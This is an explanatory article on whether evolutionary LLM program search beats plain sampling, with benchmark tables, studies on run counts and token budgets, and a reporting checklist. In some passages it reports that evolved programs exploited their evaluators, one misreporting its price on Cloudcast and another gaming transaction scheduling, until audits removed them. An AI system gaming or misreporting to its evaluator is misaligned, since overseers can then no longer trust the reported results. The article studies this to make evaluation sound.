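Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Two of these were ties, because all three methods found the same bound. These are the results for the four geometry problems:

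| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Heilbronn: smallest triangle formed by any 3 of 11 points (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Squared ratio of longest to shortest distance among 16 points (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |

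The study ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the tallies of four and six could easily change. In a separate test with the same kind of prompt, ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in only one of three runs. Still, the results show no obvious advantage for a complicated system at this budget.

Sequential sampling also resembles evolution, because the model sees earlier programs with their scores and can build on them. However, the search ignores the scores when it chooses which programs to show. The success of sequential sampling is therefore evidence against elaborate rules for choosing parents, but little evidence against building on earlier work. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten such competitions, while independent sampling did so on only two.

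### The formulation of the problem

How people set up a problem can matter more than the search. One of the nine problems asks for a function that minimizes a certain quantity. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with functions built from four terms. AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the study lowered this to 0.3521 with functions of the same form. The researchers then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, and all three methods reached 0.3482. Changing the formulation improved the result about 20 times as much as search alone had.

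This result is striking, but it comes from a problem on which every method had already reached the same limit, so only a change of formulation could help. By contrast, a better search might well help on the 11-dimensional sphere problem, where the methods finished at 402 and 438, far below the known 593.

Advice in the prompt also affects results. With its usual circle-packing prompt, which contains expert hints, ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs instead of one. The same prompt made both sampling methods slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the prompt's writers had tuned the hints to ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. A fair comparison therefore requires giving every method the same prompt, but that prompt may still suit one method better than another.

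### One run or forty

The ranking of two evolutionary systems can also change with the number of runs each one gets. Suppose system A always reaches 80%, while system B reaches 70% in nine runs out of ten and 90% in the tenth. A is ahead 90% of the time after one run each, but after forty runs each, B's best program is ahead of A's 98.5% of the time.

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues looked for such reversals on five tasks, with forty runs of 200 iterations for each of three systems. On the Heilbronn problem, the expected best scores were:

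| System | One run | Forty runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 0.0304 | 0.0350 |
| EvoX | 0.0296 | 0.0352 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.0293 | 0.0339 |

AdaEvolve leads with one run and EvoX with forty, though only narrowly. The reversal was larger on Cloudcast, the data-copying task, where EvoX moved from last place to first. But the later audit found that EvoX's highest-scoring program on that task had misreported its price, so an exploit may explain some of that change.

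The study also tested whether a fixed number of candidates is better divided into more runs or longer ones. With 800 candidates on PRISM, the request-scheduling task, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. The choice hardly affected EvoX, whose expected score was 26.254 with one long run and 26.256 with forty shorter ones. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve gained nothing after 40 iterations because it had already found the exploit that schedules three transactions.

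Doing several runs is still good advice. The best split between runs and iterations is harder to use, because the researchers could identify it only after completing the full set of runs.

### Equal tokens after an audit

The second study compared the same three systems with 8,000 independent samples per task. Oved and colleagues gave evolution and sampling the same number of tokens and removed the exploits they found. The table shows the best evolved score divided by the best sampled score, so 1.05 means the evolved score was 5% higher. Each range covers the three systems.

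| Task | Equal candidates | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of system and task, and sampling was slightly ahead on one. Evolution won by 23% to 28% on the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. The audit made the biggest single difference, cutting AdaEvolve's ratio on transaction scheduling from 5.06 to 1.02.

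Oved and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that evolution's advantage is often an artefact of the accounting. Once the exploits were removed, measuring the budget in tokens instead of candidates lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07 and raised the number of pairs within 5% from 11 to 12. Evolution's advantage on most tasks was therefore small even when it had six times the tokens. The extra samples made little difference because sampling had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of samples added nothing on circle packing and at most 3.6% on any task.

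A small percentage can also be a large improvement. On circle packing, a ratio of 1.04 means the best independent sample scored roughly 2.53, while evolution reached about 2.636. The record before AlphaEvolve was 2.634, so the 4% gain was enough to go from an ordinary packing to a record. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632 by independent sampling in the $20 comparison, which suggests that a stronger model can close much of this gap without evolution.

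### When evolution has the advantage

The token comparison stopped at 28 to 48 million tokens, about a fifth of what the evolutionary runs used in total, because the independent samples had used only that many. Evolution was still improving at that point and sampling mostly wasn't, so a longer comparison would probably have favoured evolution more.

The choice of model matters too. Oved and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the two geometry problems and got similar results. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three tasks, evolution won all nine comparisons by 6% to 59% at equal tokens, with an average ratio of 1.30. Sampling was almost as good as evolution on most of these tasks with GPT-5 mini, but that may not hold for other models.

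Evolution helps most when small changes to a good program keep improving it. The Heilbronn problem appears to be of this kind, and *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) may provide another example. It evolved small programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between users. Over ten runs of 64 candidates each, evolution kept finding better programs, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. The study gave both methods the same number of candidates, not the same number of tokens, but if prompting alone had really levelled off, more samples would not have changed the result much.

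*SMCEvolve* (2026) offers some evidence that choosing parents by score matters. On a problem of packing 21 circles, its normal method, which gradually favours better parents, reached 0.9993 of the target. Choosing parents at random reached 0.9514, and always choosing the best one reached 0.9760. However, each figure is the best of only three runs, and four of the nine modified versions finished on exactly 0.9379. The search seems to get stuck at a few packings, so one lucky run could change the ranking.

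AlphaEvolve's records probably took a much larger budget and more expert help than a $20 run would have. They are good evidence of what the whole system can do, but they don't show how much of the result came from evolution and how much from the budget. The AlphaEvolve paper tests a version without evolution on only two tasks.

A deadline can also change which method is better. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve beat a known bound much sooner with 20 parallel threads than with 2, but used more computation in total. Independent sampling is easier to run in parallel because no candidate depends on an earlier one. In the $20 comparison, the two sampling methods took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

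### Keeping only the best program

If building on earlier programs helps, it may not take islands or an archive to do it. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, test a method that remembers only one program:

1. Ask the model for 64 or 512 separate edits of the best program so far.
2. Run them all.
3. If the best of them scores at least as well as the current program, it takes that program's place.

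On three mathematical problems, they compared this with repeated sampling, which always edits the original program. They ran each method three times, with the same number of model responses. Both methods put one program in the prompt, so their token use should differ less than that of evolution and sampling from scratch.

On circle packing, hill sampling with a 20-billion-parameter open model reached 2.635983085 in under five hours on eight GPUs. This beat the best published result only in the ninth digit, so the more important finding is how simple the method was. On an Erdős problem, it lowered AlphaEvolve's bound from 0.380923 to 0.380898. Beck and colleagues also tried adding archives, subpopulations, deliberate variety or feedback from running the code on that problem, but none of these gave a significant advantage and most made the results worse.

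On the third problem, about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, hill sampling was no better than repeated sampling, and both reached only about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. The starting program looked for sets of numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets contain numbers in the millions. A separate run with a different model, no starting program and a hint about the size of the numbers reached 99%. How the problem was set up seems to have mattered here too, although the change of model may explain some of the gain.

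Hill sampling still selects by fitness and builds on earlier programs, so it counts as a simple form of evolution. Its results support the basic loop of editing the best program, but not the more elaborate systems built around that loop.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They used essentially the same simple method as their baseline and added the features of OpenEvolve and another system one at a time. They ran the resulting 30 search procedures with four models on three mathematical problems, using 3.1 million model responses in all. For each of the 12 pairs of model and problem, they ran each procedure five times and the baseline 30 or 100 times.

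No procedure was significantly better than the baseline overall. The best one usually edited the top program but chose a random earlier one 20% of the time. Its advantage had an uncorrected *p*-value of 0.023, but with so many procedures tested, one was likely to do that well by chance. The corrected value was 0.678. The full versions of OpenEvolve ranked last. With five runs per procedure, the study could have missed a modest advantage, and it did not include independent sampling. The results still give good reason to start with the simple method and add features only if tests show that they help.

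Runs that were ahead halfway through usually finished ahead, so Gupta and colleagues also tried stopping weak runs early. They started 12 runs with different procedures and kept the best 5 after a quarter of the run, 2 at the halfway point and 1 after three quarters. In total, this was equivalent to five full runs. In simulations based on the recorded runs, this approach averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five full runs of the baseline. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from one small model on the Heilbronn problem, so the benefit elsewhere may be slight.

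### Evolving software around an agent

Evolution may have another advantage when its product is reusable, because a better harness could help an agent with every later task, whereas sampling only solves the task at hand. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

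With three models and a budget of five attempts per task, the average results were:

| Method | Without tests to guide it | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts, keeping the best | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Evolving the harness | 67.4% | 69.7% |

Harness evolution with tests solved only 79.0% of the tasks, even when a success in any of the five rounds counted as a solution. But these comparisons favour repeated attempts, especially when the agent can use each task's tests to pick the right answer. A fairer test of a reusable harness is whether it helps on new tasks. The researchers evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose the best ones, and tested those on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after evolution. A test on 34 tasks could miss a gain of a few points, but the result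 gives no sign that the improvements carry over.

Harness evolution did much better when Wang and colleagues adapted the harness to one game at a time. They tested it on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover the rules by playing. Compared with an agent that revised its play but kept the same harness, it raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, gains of about 80%. On five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the gain was about 11%. The agents wrote useful tools, such as one that compares successive screens. However, the limit on ARC-AGI-3 was 2,000 game actions, so agents that changed their harness may have used more tokens than those that didn't. Wang and colleagues also didn't test whether a tool made for one game helps in another, as tools in a program library would need to.

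### A reporting checklist

A report on an evolutionary search should contain enough information to tell whether sampling would have done as well. This checklist includes an example with invented figures for the scheduler:

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Every run, including abandoned ones, with its length and final score | 5 runs of 200 candidates, with held-out scores from 81.9% to 84.6% |
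| Tokens | All model use, including retries and tuning, and the cost of evaluation | 27 million tokens and 1,000 evaluations |
| Held-out score | The chosen program's score on unused items, with its error | 84.2% on 20 later days, 1.4 points above the best sampled program (95% interval 0.5 to 2.3) |
| Audit | How many leading programs the engineers reran and how many failed | 12 rerun in a second simulator, 1 failed |
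| Sampling baseline | The best independent program for the same cost, after the same audit | 82.8%, the best of 5,400 programs for 27 million tokens |

The chosen program in the example doesn't have the highest held-out score of the five because the engineers picked it before looking at those scores. They had first retested the leading candidates on additional selection items. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) found that skipping this retest consistently lowered the final test score.

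The error in the example covers only differences between days. The comparison therefore supports the claim that this scheduler is better than the best sampled one, but another search might end with a worse scheduler. To claim that evolution is the better method, the engineers would have to repeat both the search and the sampling several times and compare the two sets of results.

Whether the gain is worthwhile depends on what the program is for. On a cluster that costs $2 million a year, an extra 1.4 points lets the same machines do 1.7% more work, which is worth about $34,000 a year. At a dollar per million tokens, each method costs $27 in model use, so the main extra cost of evolution is the engineers' time to set it up and check it. On a cluster a hundredth of the size, the gain would be worth about $340 a year, and the engineers would do better to take the best sampled program.
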